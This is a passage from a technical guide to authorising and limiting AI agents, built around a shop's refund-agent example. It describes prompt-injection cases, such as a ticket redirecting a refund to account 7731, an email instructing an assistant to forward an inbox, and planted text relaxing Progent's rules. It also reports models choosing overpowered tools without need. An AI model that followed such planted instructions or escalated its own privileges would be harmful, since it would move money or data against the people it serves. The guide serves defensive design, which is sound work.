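The planning agent complicates this because it can't pay refunds. If the identity service counts only what the planning agent may do itself, the intersection is empty and the refund agent can never pay. The shop has to record separately what the planning agent may pass on, such as refund tasks of up to £150, without letting it make payments itself.

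Sub-agents can also exceed a spending limit together even if each stays within it. Suppose the refund agent starts two sub-agents, one to refund £45 for the coat and one to refund £15 for postage. If each receives a copy of the £60 limit, neither has more authority than its parent, but together they can pay £120. The shop therefore has to divide the spending limit between them, though it can safely copy permission to read a file.

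The agent's permission can also widen by accident. If the refund agent calls the refund service with its own certificate instead of the token that came with its task, it can again refund up to £200 on any account. The refund service should therefore refuse any payment requested without a delegated token.

Even when everyone follows the standard, a system several steps away may not see the original limits. A token can list earlier actors, with the planning agent's name nested inside the refund agent's. But Jones and colleagues require services to base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor, and to treat the earlier names as "informational only". The refund service won't check whether the planning agent exceeded its £150 limit, so the identity service has to apply that limit when it issues the next token. No later check will catch a mistake. McGuinness adds that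 an earlier actor's name isn't independently authenticated just because it appears in a reissued token, so the list can help investigators but doesn't prove that each agent took part.

A request carries even less information once it leaves the organisation. The company that processes the shop's card payments might see only that the shop wants to return £60 to a card. It wouldn't know about Helen, her 12 accounts or the task, and would probably process a £600 refund too. The refund service is therefore the last place where the shop can enforce the £60 limit.

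Zhu, Krishnan and Parecki (2026), in *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, propose adding a cryptographically verifiable record of each delegation to the token, so that an agent can't gain privileges as work passes from one agent to another. This would give a distant service better evidence of who delegated to whom. To detect that a permission had expanded, the service would still need to interpret the permissions at each step, which is difficult if every company defines its own scopes.

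### Permission lists and capabilities

The shop can store its permission matrix by column or by row. If it stores the matrix by column, each resource has a permission list showing who may use it. The refund service's list contains the refund agent and its £200 limit. If it stores the matrix by row, each requester holds capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify one resource and permit certain actions on it.

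Hardy proposed using capabilities to fix the compiler's problem. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging notes. A user with no right to the billing file couldn't give the compiler a capability for it. The compiler also wouldn't need file names, so nobody could mislead it by supplying one.

The same approach helps against planted instructions. Suppose a line in a support ticket tells the agents to credit account 7731 instead of 1042. If the refund service checks only a permission list, the model may write "7731" in its tool call, and the service will allow the refund because the refund agent has permission to refund any account. A capability for account 1042 fixes the account, so the tool call doesn't need a field for it. This works only if the scaffolding attaches the capability that came with the task. If the model can choose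 among hundreds of capabilities, an attacker can try to make it choose the wrong one.

Capabilities handle delegation better than permission lists because an agent can give a sub-agent a narrower ticket without asking an administrator to edit anything. With permission lists alone, the shop's 100 refunds a day would require 100 temporary entries, which a person or program would later have to remove.

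Access is easier to revoke with permission lists than with capabilities. The shop deletes one entry, and the next request fails if the service checks the list every time. A capability is harder to revoke because it may have been copied to several machines, and the shop may not know which. The usual solutions are to make capabilities expire quickly or to have each one point to a central record that the shop can delete. Using a central record brings back much of the central checking that capabilities were meant to avoid.

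Hardy wanted capabilities to be the foundation of the whole system, and warned that systems that added them to older mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both. He reported that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones built on lists, and performed very well. He was not a neutral judge, because his employer, Key Logic, had built such a system and held a patent on part of it.

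Delegated OAuth tokens resemble capabilities, because the agent carries them and they can cover a single action. The shop could keep the three agents' standing limits in a permission list and issue a short-lived token for each refund. Hardy might have objected to this mixture. The shop would have to keep two sets of rules correct, but that seems manageable with three agents.

### Revoking delegated authority

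If Helen leaves the shop at two o'clock and a manager closes her account, the refund agent may still hold tokens issued on her authority. Jones and colleagues treat a token exchange as a one-time event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one. Cancelling Helen's token therefore doesn't cancel the tokens made from it unless the shop sets up its system to do so.

A chain of agents can extend the delay. Suppose every token lasts an hour and Helen's is issued at noon. The planning agent exchanges it at 12:59 for a token that lasts until 13:59, and at 13:58 the refund agent exchanges that for one that lasts until 14:58. Helen's authority then lasts almost three hours instead of one. To prevent this, the identity service should never issue a token that expires later than the one exchanged for it.

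The shop should also avoid giving the refund agent a refresh token, which can be used to get new access tokens after the original expires. Jones and colleagues allow refresh tokens for work that must continue when the user is absent, but a £60 refund takes seconds, and if it fails, Helen or a colleague can ask again.

Short expiry times limit the delay but don't remove it. For faster revocation, the refund service can check Helen's current permissions at each request instead of relying on those she had when the identity service issued the token. Alternatively, the identity service can record which token each new one came from and cancel all the descendants of Helen's token together. The services then need a way to learn about the cancellation. One candidate is the Token Status List, a draft format for publishing token status, listed in the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet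 Drafts*.

The shop also needs to be able to revoke authority from the agent's side. If it retires the refund agent because of a fault, it should cancel the agent's own certificate and the tokens the agent holds for every member of staff. Cancelling these does not recover money the agent has already paid out.

### Agents that belong to customers

So far the shop has controlled both Helen's account and the agent that acts for her. A customer's shopping agent is harder to handle, especially if the customer has given it her password. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, want a service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action.

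They propose three linked tokens, built on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that lets a website confirm who someone is through a separate identity provider:

- A user token identifies the customer, as it does when people sign in to websites today.
- An agent token identifies the agent, and can describe what it is able to do and where it tends to fail.
- A delegation token, signed by the customer, refers to the other two tokens and states what the agent may do. It should also include an expiry time or an address where the shop can check for revocation.

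In the token exchange described earlier, the identity service vouches for Helen's delegation. Here the customer signs the delegation herself, which gives the shop better evidence that she agreed. But she needs a signing key and some understanding of what she is signing. Most shoppers would probably leave both to the company that makes the agent, and a careless company could weaken the evidence considerably.

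The description of the agent's limitations is useful even when nobody is attacking. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that signs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it every record, including a specialist's video assessment, which the agent can't process because it reads only text. The agent makes a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it didn't use all the information. If the portal had received a description of the agent as text-only, it could have prompted a person to review the video.

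South and colleagues prefer to express the customer's limits as structured rules that list the files, services and other resources an agent may use. Ordinary software can enforce such rules even if someone has tricked the model. A sentence such as "don't touch my private emails" is easy to write, but a model may interpret it differently each time. A model would therefore translate the customer's sentence into rules, which she would correct and approve.

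South and colleagues leave to future work the question of how reliably models do this translation. The final approval may not catch many errors, and they warn of "prompt fatigue", where people who see too many permission requests grant them without reading.

### The IETF drafts

The IETF is working on several of these problems. On 4 June 2026 it approved a new charter for its OAuth working group, *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), which includes authorisation for automated agents that act on behalf of users, within one organisation or across several. Three days earlier, according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher told the group he had counted 32 drafts about agents in six months, seven of them on delegation, and that this was more than he could process, even using an AI model to help sort them.

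Anyone can submit an individual draft, and it expires after six months unless its authors renew it. A working group may adopt a draft and develop it further, but that doesn't yet make it a standard. Besides McGuinness's draft and the one by Zhu and colleagues, several others deal with agents:

- Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, explain how to apply existing standards to agents without a new protocol.
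- Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed that a request for a user's authorisation identify the specific agent, which would then have to authenticate itself to get its token.
- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combine evidence of the user's consent with delegation through several agents and identity across organisations.

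Three of the OAuth working group's own documents would also help with chains. Transaction Tokens would carry the identities of the user and the program through a series of calls inside one organisation. Identity and Authorization Chaining would preserve this information when a request moves to another organisation. The Identity Assertion Authorization Grant would let an application reach another company's service through the sign-in provider that both already trust.

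| Draft | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Senarath and Dissanayaka | Individual | Expired on 26 February 2026 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Individual | Dated March 2026, with a six-month life unless renewed |
| McGuinness | Individual | Dated April 2026, expiring on 1 November 2026 unless renewed |
| Liu and colleagues | Individual | Dated July 2026, expiring on 7 January 2027 unless renewed |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Adopted by the IETF's working group on identity for programs | Replaced by the group's own version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims |
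| Transaction Tokens | OAuth working group | Version 8 in March 2026, with submission for IETF approval planned for December |
| Identity and Authorization Chaining | OAuth working group | Version 14 in June 2026 |
| Identity Assertion Authorization Grant | OAuth working group | Version 4 in May 2026 |
| Token Status List | OAuth working group | Version 20 in April 2026 |

People in the field disagree about whether OAuth can support all this. *Authorization use cases* (2026), an individual draft from August, identifies "fundamental mismatches" between OAuth and what agents need. *DAAP* (2026), another individual draft from the same month, accepts that agents put more pressure on OAuth but argues that this doesn't justify replacing it. At the June meeting, Dick Hardt said OAuth lacks the right foundation and pointed to three deployments of a different protocol, AAuth. Fletcher wanted a way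 to represent agents that does more than name a user and an actor. Pieter Kasselman expected short-term repairs to existing systems alongside replacements that could take nearly a decade.

The shop can control its own agents before any of the competing proposals wins. Token exchange is already a published standard, and the shop can define its own scopes and apply the intersection rule in its own identity service. It has fewer good options for customers' agents, because the shop, the customer's identity provider and the agent's maker would all have to agree on what the tokens mean.

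## Choosing the fewest permissions a task needs

The token for Helen's coat refund allowed up to £60 on account 1042 because the task needed no more than that. The intersection rule works only if somebody has identified what each task needs. Staff can do most of this in advance for the refund agent, but some of it has to be done while a general assistant is running, when the assistant may already have read a stranger's instructions.

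### A procedure for narrowing permissions

The shop could follow six steps for each agent:

1. List every action the task needs, including those that only read data.
2. Mark each action by how much harm it could do and whether anyone could reverse it.
3. Remove every tool that the listed actions don't use.
4. Restrict the arguments of the remaining tools, for example to one customer account.
5. Limit the amount, the number of uses and the duration.
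6. Withhold dangerous permissions until the task needs them, and withdraw them afterwards.

The second step needs a consistent scale. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) sorts tools into three risk levels. A low-risk tool only reads data or changes the agent's own working notes. A medium-risk tool changes the user's data in a way that the user can undo. A high-risk tool does something irreversible or visible to outsiders, or transfers value. Borderline tools get the higher level, because overrating a tool's risk only adds an extra check.

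The refund agent's list has two actions. Reading a refund task is low risk, but paying a refund is high risk because the shop may never get the money back. The payment company's toolkit might also include tools for charging cards, exporting transactions and changing the shop's bank details. The agent needs none of these, so the shop removes them.

The limits should also cover the data that tools return to the model, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). The refund service has to read the customer's order to check a refund, but it can return only "paid" or "refused" to the refund agent, so the agent has no addresses to leak if it is hijacked.

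A permission can be right for every request and still last too long. *CreepScope* (2026) treats correctness and duration as separate properties. If the coat refund goes through at 13:55 and its token expires at 14:10, the agent spends 15 minutes holding a permission it no longer needs. The refund service can prevent this by cancelling the token as soon as it pays the refund.

### From £8 million to £60

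The refund agent's own permission lets it issue one £200 refund to each of 40,000 accounts, which exposes £8 million. At one refund a second, paying it all out would take about 11 hours, so an attacker who hijacked the agent at closing time could have paid out most of the money by morning.

Suppose that 3,000 customers bought something in the past month, and that 100 of them have a refund task today. The shop could narrow the permission in stages:

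| What the refund agent may pay | Largest loss, with one refund per account |
|---|---|
| Up to £200 on any account | £8,000,000 |
| Up to £200 on accounts with a purchase in the past month | £600,000 |
| Up to £200 on accounts with a refund task today | £20,000 |
| Up to £60 on account 1042 | £60 |

The first reduction requires one extra rule in the refund service's code and removes more than 90 per cent of the exposure. The last requires a separate token for each order. Every row is based on the refund service allowing only one refund per account.

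The third row also depends on an accurate task list. The planning agent writes the tasks after reading summaries of strangers' tickets, so an instruction planted in a ticket could add a hundred false tasks. The shop should therefore take the price and the account from the order record, which customers can't write to. A limit on each day's total refunds would catch some of the remaining false ones. If refunds normally come to £5,000 a day, the service could stop at £10,000 and call a member of staff.

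### When nobody knows the actions in advance

The procedure assumes that someone can write the list in the first step, but this is difficult when an agent's actions are hard to predict, the problem behind NIST's question. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to do whatever an email from Alice says. The email's subject is "TODOs for the week", so nobody can tell which tools the job requires until the assistant opens it. The email asks the assistant to summarize recent emails and post the summary to Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

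The assistant needs new permissions to finish the job, but the attacker also needs it to get new permissions, and both requests arrive as text returned by a tool.

Even a fully known task may have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines cases where two sets are each sufficient and neither contains the other. For example, an agent could confirm that a customer paid for a coat by reading either the order history or the card payments. Counting permissions doesn't show which would do more harm if it leaked, so someone has to decide.

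### Fixed roles

The oldest approach is to give each agent a role and attach permissions to the role. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends using roles to set a lasting outer limit on the kinds of action an agent may take, with tighter limits inside it for each step of a task. The shop's matrix already assigns permissions by role, with one row for each of its three roles.

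The advantage of a role is that nothing the agent reads can change it, so no wording in a ticket will add a column to the refund agent's row. But a role has to cover every task the agent might do, so it is usually broader than any one task requires. Alice's assistant would need a role that includes sending email, and that role would also allow it to follow the planted instruction to forward the inbox.

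Del Rosario and colleagues offer design guidance without experiments, so they have no figures for attacks stopped or tasks completed. There is some evidence that people set fixed permissions too broadly. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 published "skills" (packages that teach an agent a particular kind of job) and confirmed that 6,590, nearly one in ten, could take actions beyond the user's task. In tests, controls meant to block those actions cut them by 88.56 per cent, and legitimate tasks still finished.

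Roles can also be too broad to limit what an agent does with a tool. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several frameworks for building agents and found that they limit which tools an agent has but don't, by default, authorise each call. With such a framework, a shop could restrict its refund agent to the refund tool but still let the model choose the account and the amount.

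### Rules generated for each task

A second answer is to write new rules for each task. Progent, built by Shi and colleagues, uses a language model to do this. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. The rule for refunding the coat might be `allow pay_refund when account == 1042 and amount <= 60`. Ordinary code checks every tool call against the rules, applies any "forbid" rule before the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent then gets a message explaining the refusal, so it can try another way to finish the task.

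The rules change as the agent works:

1. A model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes the first rules.
2. After each tool call, a model decides whether the rules might need to change. At this point it sees the call but not the result, which might contain planted text.
3. If a change seems necessary, the model reads the result and proposes new rules.
4. An SMT solver, a program that checks logical formulas, looks for any call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would not.
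5. If there is none, Progent applies the change automatically. If there is one, the change needs approval.

A policy change can take effect without approval only if the new policy allows no calls that the old one didn't. Lowering the spending limit for a coat from £60 to £45 meets this condition, but raising it to £100 needs approval. Replacing account 1042 with account 7731 also needs approval because the old policy didn't allow calls to 7731, even though the agent would still have access to only one account.

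In the paper's May 2026 version, Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted instructions. When GPT-4o acted as the agent and also wrote the rules, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Many of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many useful tasks as before, but show this only in charts, without figures.

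Progent helps newer models less because they resist more attacks unaided. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 6.8 to 0.5 per cent. In a team of one coordinating agent and six specialists, rather like the shop's, it stopped more than 95 per cent of the attacks that had previously worked.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) chooses an agent's permissions without involving the model. It is designed for assistants that connect to a user's own services, such as Gmail or Dropbox. It groups tool calls by the OAuth scopes that those services already publish, and treats a group that covers more tools as more sensitive. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope uses integer linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the minimal set of groups that covers every call in the plan. The user then approves any permission not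 already granted, much as they would for a phone app.

The researchers tested MiniScope on invented requests for ten real applications. Commercial language models doing the same job chose the smallest set of permissions in only 70 to 83 per cent of cases, and open models in 20 to 34 per cent. MiniScope also found six existing connectors with broader permissions than they needed, and added at most 7 per cent to running time. These figures come from the first version of the paper, dated December 2025, which measured how small the permissions were and how much effort users spent, but not how often attacks succeeded. MiniScope doesn't restrict anything more finely than a scope. If the shop has one scope for paying refunds, MiniScope can grant or withhold it, but can't limit it to a £60 refund on account 1042.

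AgentSandbox, a design from *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025), restricts information as well as actions. It separates a lasting agent, which stores the user's history, from a temporary agent created for one task. A filter passes the temporary agent only the details it needs, and a firewall with fixed rules checks its messages to and from the outside. After the task, the system discards the temporary agent, along with any planted instruction it has picked up.

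The system refines the filter's rules by scoring how well each version protects private data and completes tasks. The rules are prompts, so they work only as well as a model follows them. With the filter, an average of 4.34 per cent of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded across AgentDojo's four kinds of task. Zhang and colleagues give the average without any defence as 58.84 per cent in their text, but the attack rates in their table average 44.35 per cent. The higher number matches the table's average for useful tasks completed under attack, so it is probably a copying error. The improvement is still large, but smaller than the text suggests.

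### What the rule writer reads and who approves

In Progent, one model writes the rules that restrict another, so an attacker who can influence the rule-writer may not need to defeat the model it restricts. The initial rules are fairly safe because their writer reads only the user's request and the tool list. Even without later updates, these rules reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) uses the same precaution for coding agents. Its software turns a model's prediction of the needed permissions into a limit for the whole task before the model sees any project files or tool output. Sub-agents can use only permissions within that limit.

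Both designs assume that the request is honest, but the shop can't assume that about a ticket. If it passed a customer's words to the rule writer as the user's request, a fraudulent customer could help write the rules for his own refund, so the request has to come from Helen or another member of staff.

Later changes to the rules are more exposed to attack because the rule writer reads tool results. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned in March that planted text might lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its rules. In the version of Progent published two months later, the solver catches every change that expands permissions, and someone has to approve it. How much protection this gives depends on who approves the changes.

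The main results come from the most permissive arrangement, in which the system approved every expansion automatically. The solver guarantees nothing under automatic approval, so the 1.0 per cent figure shows only that these particular attacks seldom misled GPT-4o while it was writing rules. Slightly fewer attacks succeeded when the system refused every expansion, and none succeeded when a person reviewed the first rules and each expansion.

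Staff may have time to review expansions, since these made up only 6 per cent of the updates on AgentDojo. If each of the shop's 2,000 daily tickets led to one update and the same proportion held, staff would have 120 expansions to review. At 30 seconds each, that would take an hour, though people who approve 120 requests a day may stop reading them closely.

The solver also can't check whether a narrower rule is the right one. Suppose the current rule allows a £60 refund to any account, and a planted instruction causes the rule writer to restrict it to account 7731. Progent would apply the change without asking for approval because it narrows the rule. The agent gains no new permissions, but it can no longer make the correct refund and can still make the wrong one. The later checks therefore provide little protection unless the first rule is narrow.

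MiniScope has a similar weak point. Its optimiser can't be manipulated into choosing more permissions than the plan requires, but the plan comes from an agent that may have been hijacked. If the plan includes deleting emails, the optimiser will include permission to delete them, and the user has to notice. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18 to 60 per cent of requests, depending on the type of user. The upper end of that range could cause the same fatigue.

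The shop doesn't need a model to write rules for refunds. Ordinary code can copy the account and the price from the order record into a fixed template. A rule-writing model makes more sense for work too varied for templates.

### Showing the model only the next step's tools

Most of these systems let a model attempt a forbidden call and then block it. An alternative is to hide the tool until the agent needs it. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend this for agents that write a full plan before they start. For example, an agent has only the calculator while it works out a total, and gets the email tool when it reaches the step that sends the result.

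Iyer and Babu developed a more formal version, called risk-aware causal gating, in June 2026. Each tool has a record of the facts that must be known before it can run, the facts it produces, its risk level and any authorisation it requires, such as "refund approved" for the refund tool. At each step, the software finds the best route from the known facts to the goal and shows the model only the next tools on that route. It hides a medium- or high-risk tool until the required authorisation is among the known facts. If no trusted step can supply the authorisation, the tool stays hidden and the software prompts a person for help.

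The best route is the one with the lowest score:

score = total cost of the steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk step adds 0 to the risk total, a medium-risk step adds 1 and a high-risk step adds 4. The operator chooses λ, which sets how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid danger. Suppose the planning agent has to remove a duplicate refund task, and each step adds 1 to the score. It could delete the duplicate in one high-risk step, for a score of 1 + 4λ. Or it could find the original, read it and move the duplicate to an archive, which takes two low-risk steps and one medium-risk step, for a score of 3 + λ. The lower score wins. With λ at 0, the agent deletes the duplicate, because deletion scores 1 and archiving scores 3. With λ at 2, the setting that Iyer and Babu recommend, it archives the duplicate, because archiving scores 5 and deletion scores 9.

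They tested the method with 100 simulated tools and seven models, including Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS 120B. Each model faced 240 attacks, which combined 80 tasks with three wordings of the planted instruction. When the software chose tools by usefulness alone, the models made the attacker's high-risk call in 25 per cent of trials. When it also used risk and authorisation to choose tools, the models never made that call. Every model finished all the tasks that required an authorised high-risk action, and used about 17 per cent more tokens.

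All seven models produced the same two attack rates, which reflects the test more than the models. Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks themselves, and in 20 of the 80 the older method exposed a dangerous tool too early, which accounts for the 25 per cent rate. The fall to zero follows almost by definition, since a model can't call a tool that the software has made unavailable. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works when the tool records are correct, but Iyer and Babu have not yet tested it on tasks written by anyone else.

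The protection depends on who can declare a refund "approved". When the researchers let planted text set the authorisation, attacks again succeeded in 25 per cent of trials. Their benchmark also accepts some fairly weak evidence. Once the agent has read an email, verified details about the message are enough to confirm its sender as a recipient. That check wouldn't stop a dishonest customer, who really is the sender of his own ticket, so the shop would need approval to come from the order record or a member of staff.

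### Training the model to prefer weaker tools

The fourth answer leaves several tools available and trains the model to choose the least powerful one that can do the task. In June 2026, Yang, Bu and colleagues measured how often models fail to do this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. They wrote 544 scenarios in eight fields, such as databases and healthcare. Each scenario offered three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could complete the task. The low-privilege tools sometimes returned a temporary fault, such as a connection error.

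Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. Faults made the behaviour much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after trying one weaker tool and in 35 after trying two. A person might also look for another way after two connection errors, but this behaviour means that an ordinary outage can lead an agent to use its most dangerous tools, even without an attacker.

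General safety training didn't fix this. One method reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour on a standard test from 41.9 to 6.7, but the model's unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Refusing an obviously harmful request is apparently a different skill from choosing the weaker of two permitted tools. Instructions in the prompt to prefer weaker tools helped, but less once tools began to fail.

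Yang and colleagues then trained models for this purpose. They first used worked examples of good choices, then reinforcement learning that gave the highest reward for finishing with a weak tool and the lowest for going straight to a powerful one. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9 to 27.02 per cent. Its scores on general knowledge and mathematics each fell by less than one point.

The study measured tool choice, so it doesn't show whether the trained models resist prompt injection. A model that still chooses excessively powerful tools in 27 per cent of scenarios also needs external limits on its access. Training seems most useful within a role that already excludes the most dangerous tools, where it can reduce refusals and the damage from mistakes that the rules allow. The refund agent has no stronger tool to choose, so the shop would gain little from this training.

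### When permissions combine

Each of these methods can give every agent reasonable permissions and still leave a dangerous combination. The ticket agent can't pay refunds, but it could still trigger one, because it writes summaries for the planning agent, which sends tasks to the refund agent. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes that organisations also limit each agent's "effective autonomy", which includes the actions of every agent it can influence, directly or through a chain.

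Parisel's method counts only links that span distant or sensitive parts of an organisation. It arranges the organisation's resources in a tree. If the smallest branch containing two different resources is at depth D, the distance between them is 2^−(2D+1), multiplied by a number from 1 to 2 for sensitivity. Suppose the tickets, summaries and task list are in the shop's support branch, and the refund service is in its finance branch. Before the multiplier, two resources in the support branch, where D is 1, are 2^−3 = 0.125 apart. The task list and the refund service share only the root of the tree, where D is 0, so they are 2^−1 = 0.5 apart.

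For agents that can message each other, the link's strength is the largest distance between any of their actions. The organisation sets a threshold and ignores weaker links. With a threshold of 0.1, both of the shop's links count, and the ticket agent's effective autonomy includes paying refunds. With a threshold of 0.3, the link between the ticket agent and the planning agent is ignored, so the warning disappears.

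The result also depends on how the agents communicate. If they pass work only through shared lists, the formula compares what one agent writes with what the next one reads. In the shop, each agent reads the same list the previous one wrote to, so the distance is zero and any threshold above zero hides the route. Parisel leaves such exchanges to ordinary access controls. The theory is illustrated with a worked example rather than measurements. With only three agents, the shop would do better to draw the links on paper and follow the arrows from the tickets to the money.

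### What tight permissions cost

Developers have an understandable reason to resist limiting an agent's permissions. People use agents because they can work out how to do a task themselves, and each missing permission rules out an approach that might have worked. If a refund agent has so few permissions that it refuses legitimate refunds, it is safe but not very useful.

The AgentDojo results that Zhang and colleagues published give some idea of the cost. Their percentages for the four kinds of task correspond to these totals:

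| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack, out of 97 | Attacks that succeeded, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 44.35% |
| AgentSandbox | 77 | 4.34% |
| Choosing tools at the start and removing the rest | 68 | 8.90% |
| Stopping when a detector suspects an injection | 38 | 6.79% |

AgentSandbox completed three fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Removing whole tools at the start reduced the number of completed tasks by 12 and stopped fewer attacks than AgentSandbox did. Shi and colleagues found the same weakness in that method when they compared it with Progent. The method does not restrict a tool's arguments, so it either blocks a tool that the task needs or allows any use of it. In these tests, much of the lost usefulness came from crude limits, and finer limits were safer and reduced usefulness less.

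Restrictions can help an agent finish its work during an attack, because an agent that follows a planted instruction often abandons its original task. Under attack, the average completion rate rose from 58.84 per cent without a defence to 65.04 per cent with AgentSandbox. But in banking, the tasks most like the shop's refunds, it fell from 78.47 to 67.36 per cent. These results cover one 2024 model and one style of attack, and a difference of three tasks in 97 could easily change in another run.

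Poor settings can prevent agents from completing far more tasks. When Iyer and Babu set λ to 0.5 instead of 2, their software hid the necessary tool from the agent in half of the tasks that required an authorised action. Completion rates also leave out the time people spend on approvals. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends that evaluations report wrong refusals, delays and the burden on users alongside the attacks prevented.

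If tighter permissions reduced the share of refunds the shop's agent completes by as much as in AgentSandbox, staff would handle about three more of the 100 daily refunds. At five minutes each, that would add 15 minutes of work a day, while the restrictions would remove most of an £8 million exposure. Permissions are harder to choose for an assistant with access to someone's whole mailbox, because its tasks vary more and its user has to judge each new permission while trying to get something else done.

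## Checking every request and refusing when permission is not shown

The coat refund now has a registered agent, a token naming Helen and a limit of £60. These restrict the agent only if software checks each request against them before any money moves. Every request must pass through the enforcement point, and the policy decision point determines whether the request is allowed. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST's guide to zero trust, uses these names. Zero trust is an approach to network design in which being inside the network does not by itself earn a requester any trust.

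### One refund from request to payment

Suppose the refund agent asks for the £60 at 14:05, five minutes before its token expires.

1. The agent's scaffolding sends the tool call, the agent's certificate and the delegated token to the enforcement point, which stands in front of the refund service.
2. The enforcement point looks for the agent in the registry. It also checks the token's signature, intended recipient and expiry time.
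3. It gathers the facts that the rules need. The amount comes from the tool call. The price, the age of the order and any earlier refund come from the order record.
4. It asks the decision point whether this requester may take this action on this account in these circumstances.
5. The decision point compares the question with the shop's rules and returns "allow" or "deny", along with the rules that settled it.
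6. On "allow", the enforcement point forwards exactly the call it checked. On "deny", or if no answer comes, it forwards nothing. It records the request and the outcome in both cases.

The refund service must accept calls only from the enforcement point, or an agent could call the service directly. Separating the decision from the enforcement lets the shop keep its rules in one place, where staff can read and test them, rather than in the code of every tool.

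AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a commercial product built this way. A gateway between the agents and their tools enforces the decisions of a "policy engine". The gateway uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling tools. But according to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, the policy engine checks only requests for tools. The gateway always allows requests for the other two things MCP can offer, stored prompts and "resources" such as files. If the shop published its customer records as a resource, any agent that the gateway accepted could read them without a policy check.

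The source of each fact in the third step also matters. In AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, Liana Hadarean and Jean-Baptiste Tristan distinguish facts in a signed token, which the model can't alter, from the inputs to a tool call, which the model writes. The two are easy to confuse. One of their own examples bans refunds more than 90 days after the order but reads the order date from the tool's inputs, so a hijacked agent could get past the ban by giving yesterday's date. The shop would then pay the refund even though the rule was correct and the engine applied it correctly. The shop's enforcement point therefore takes the date from the order record.

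### Seven situations and their answers

A designer should settle in advance what happens in each case below. The shop's answers would be:

| Situation | Example | Answer | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid permission | £60 on account 1042, requested at 14:05 | Permit | The service pays and cancels the token |
| Explicit ban | The order is 120 days old and the limit is 90 | Refuse, even if another rule permits it | The agent tells Helen about the ban |
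| No matching rule | The agent asks to export card transactions | Refuse | The agent's owner decides whether it needs a new rule |
| Expired token | The request arrives at 14:12 | Refuse | The scaffolding may ask the identity service for a new token, which means checking Helen's rights again |
| Unknown agent | The registry doesn't list the certificate's name | Refuse before looking at the rules | Security staff get an alert |
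| Missing data | The order record has no date | Refuse | Staff complete the record |
| Decision service down | No answer within two seconds | Refuse | The refund waits in a queue |

Six of the seven answers are refusals, which follows from the 1975 argument that people notice a wrong refusal sooner than a wrong permit. The last four rows deserve the most attention from a reviewer because no policy rule covers them. They depend on how the enforcement point's programmers handled errors and missing replies, and tests of ordinary refunds will never run that code.

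The log should record why a request failed. In Classmethod's *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine*, a developer describes adding a policy engine to an existing AgentCore gateway and getting an internal server error. He first took the error for a refusal, but no policy check had taken place because the gateway lacked permission to access the engine. If a log records both refusals and errors like this one only as "failed", staff might waste time rewriting a correct rule.

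### Permissions and bans in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language that AWS developed for writing authorisation rules, and AgentCore uses it. Each rule either permits or forbids. It names a requester, an action and a resource, any of which the writer can leave open, and may add conditions. Two rules for the shop might look like this, with amounts in pence:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
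  action == Action::"payRefund",
  resource
) when { context.amount <= 20000 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"payRefund",
  resource
) when { context.orderAgeDays > 90 };
```

The first lets the refund agent pay up to £200. The second bans everyone from refunding an order more than 90 days old. Cedar's documentation gives three steps for combining such rules. If any ban applies, the answer is "deny". If no ban applies and at least one permission does, the answer is "allow". If nothing applies, the answer is "deny". Four requests show the results:

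| Request | Permission | Ban | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
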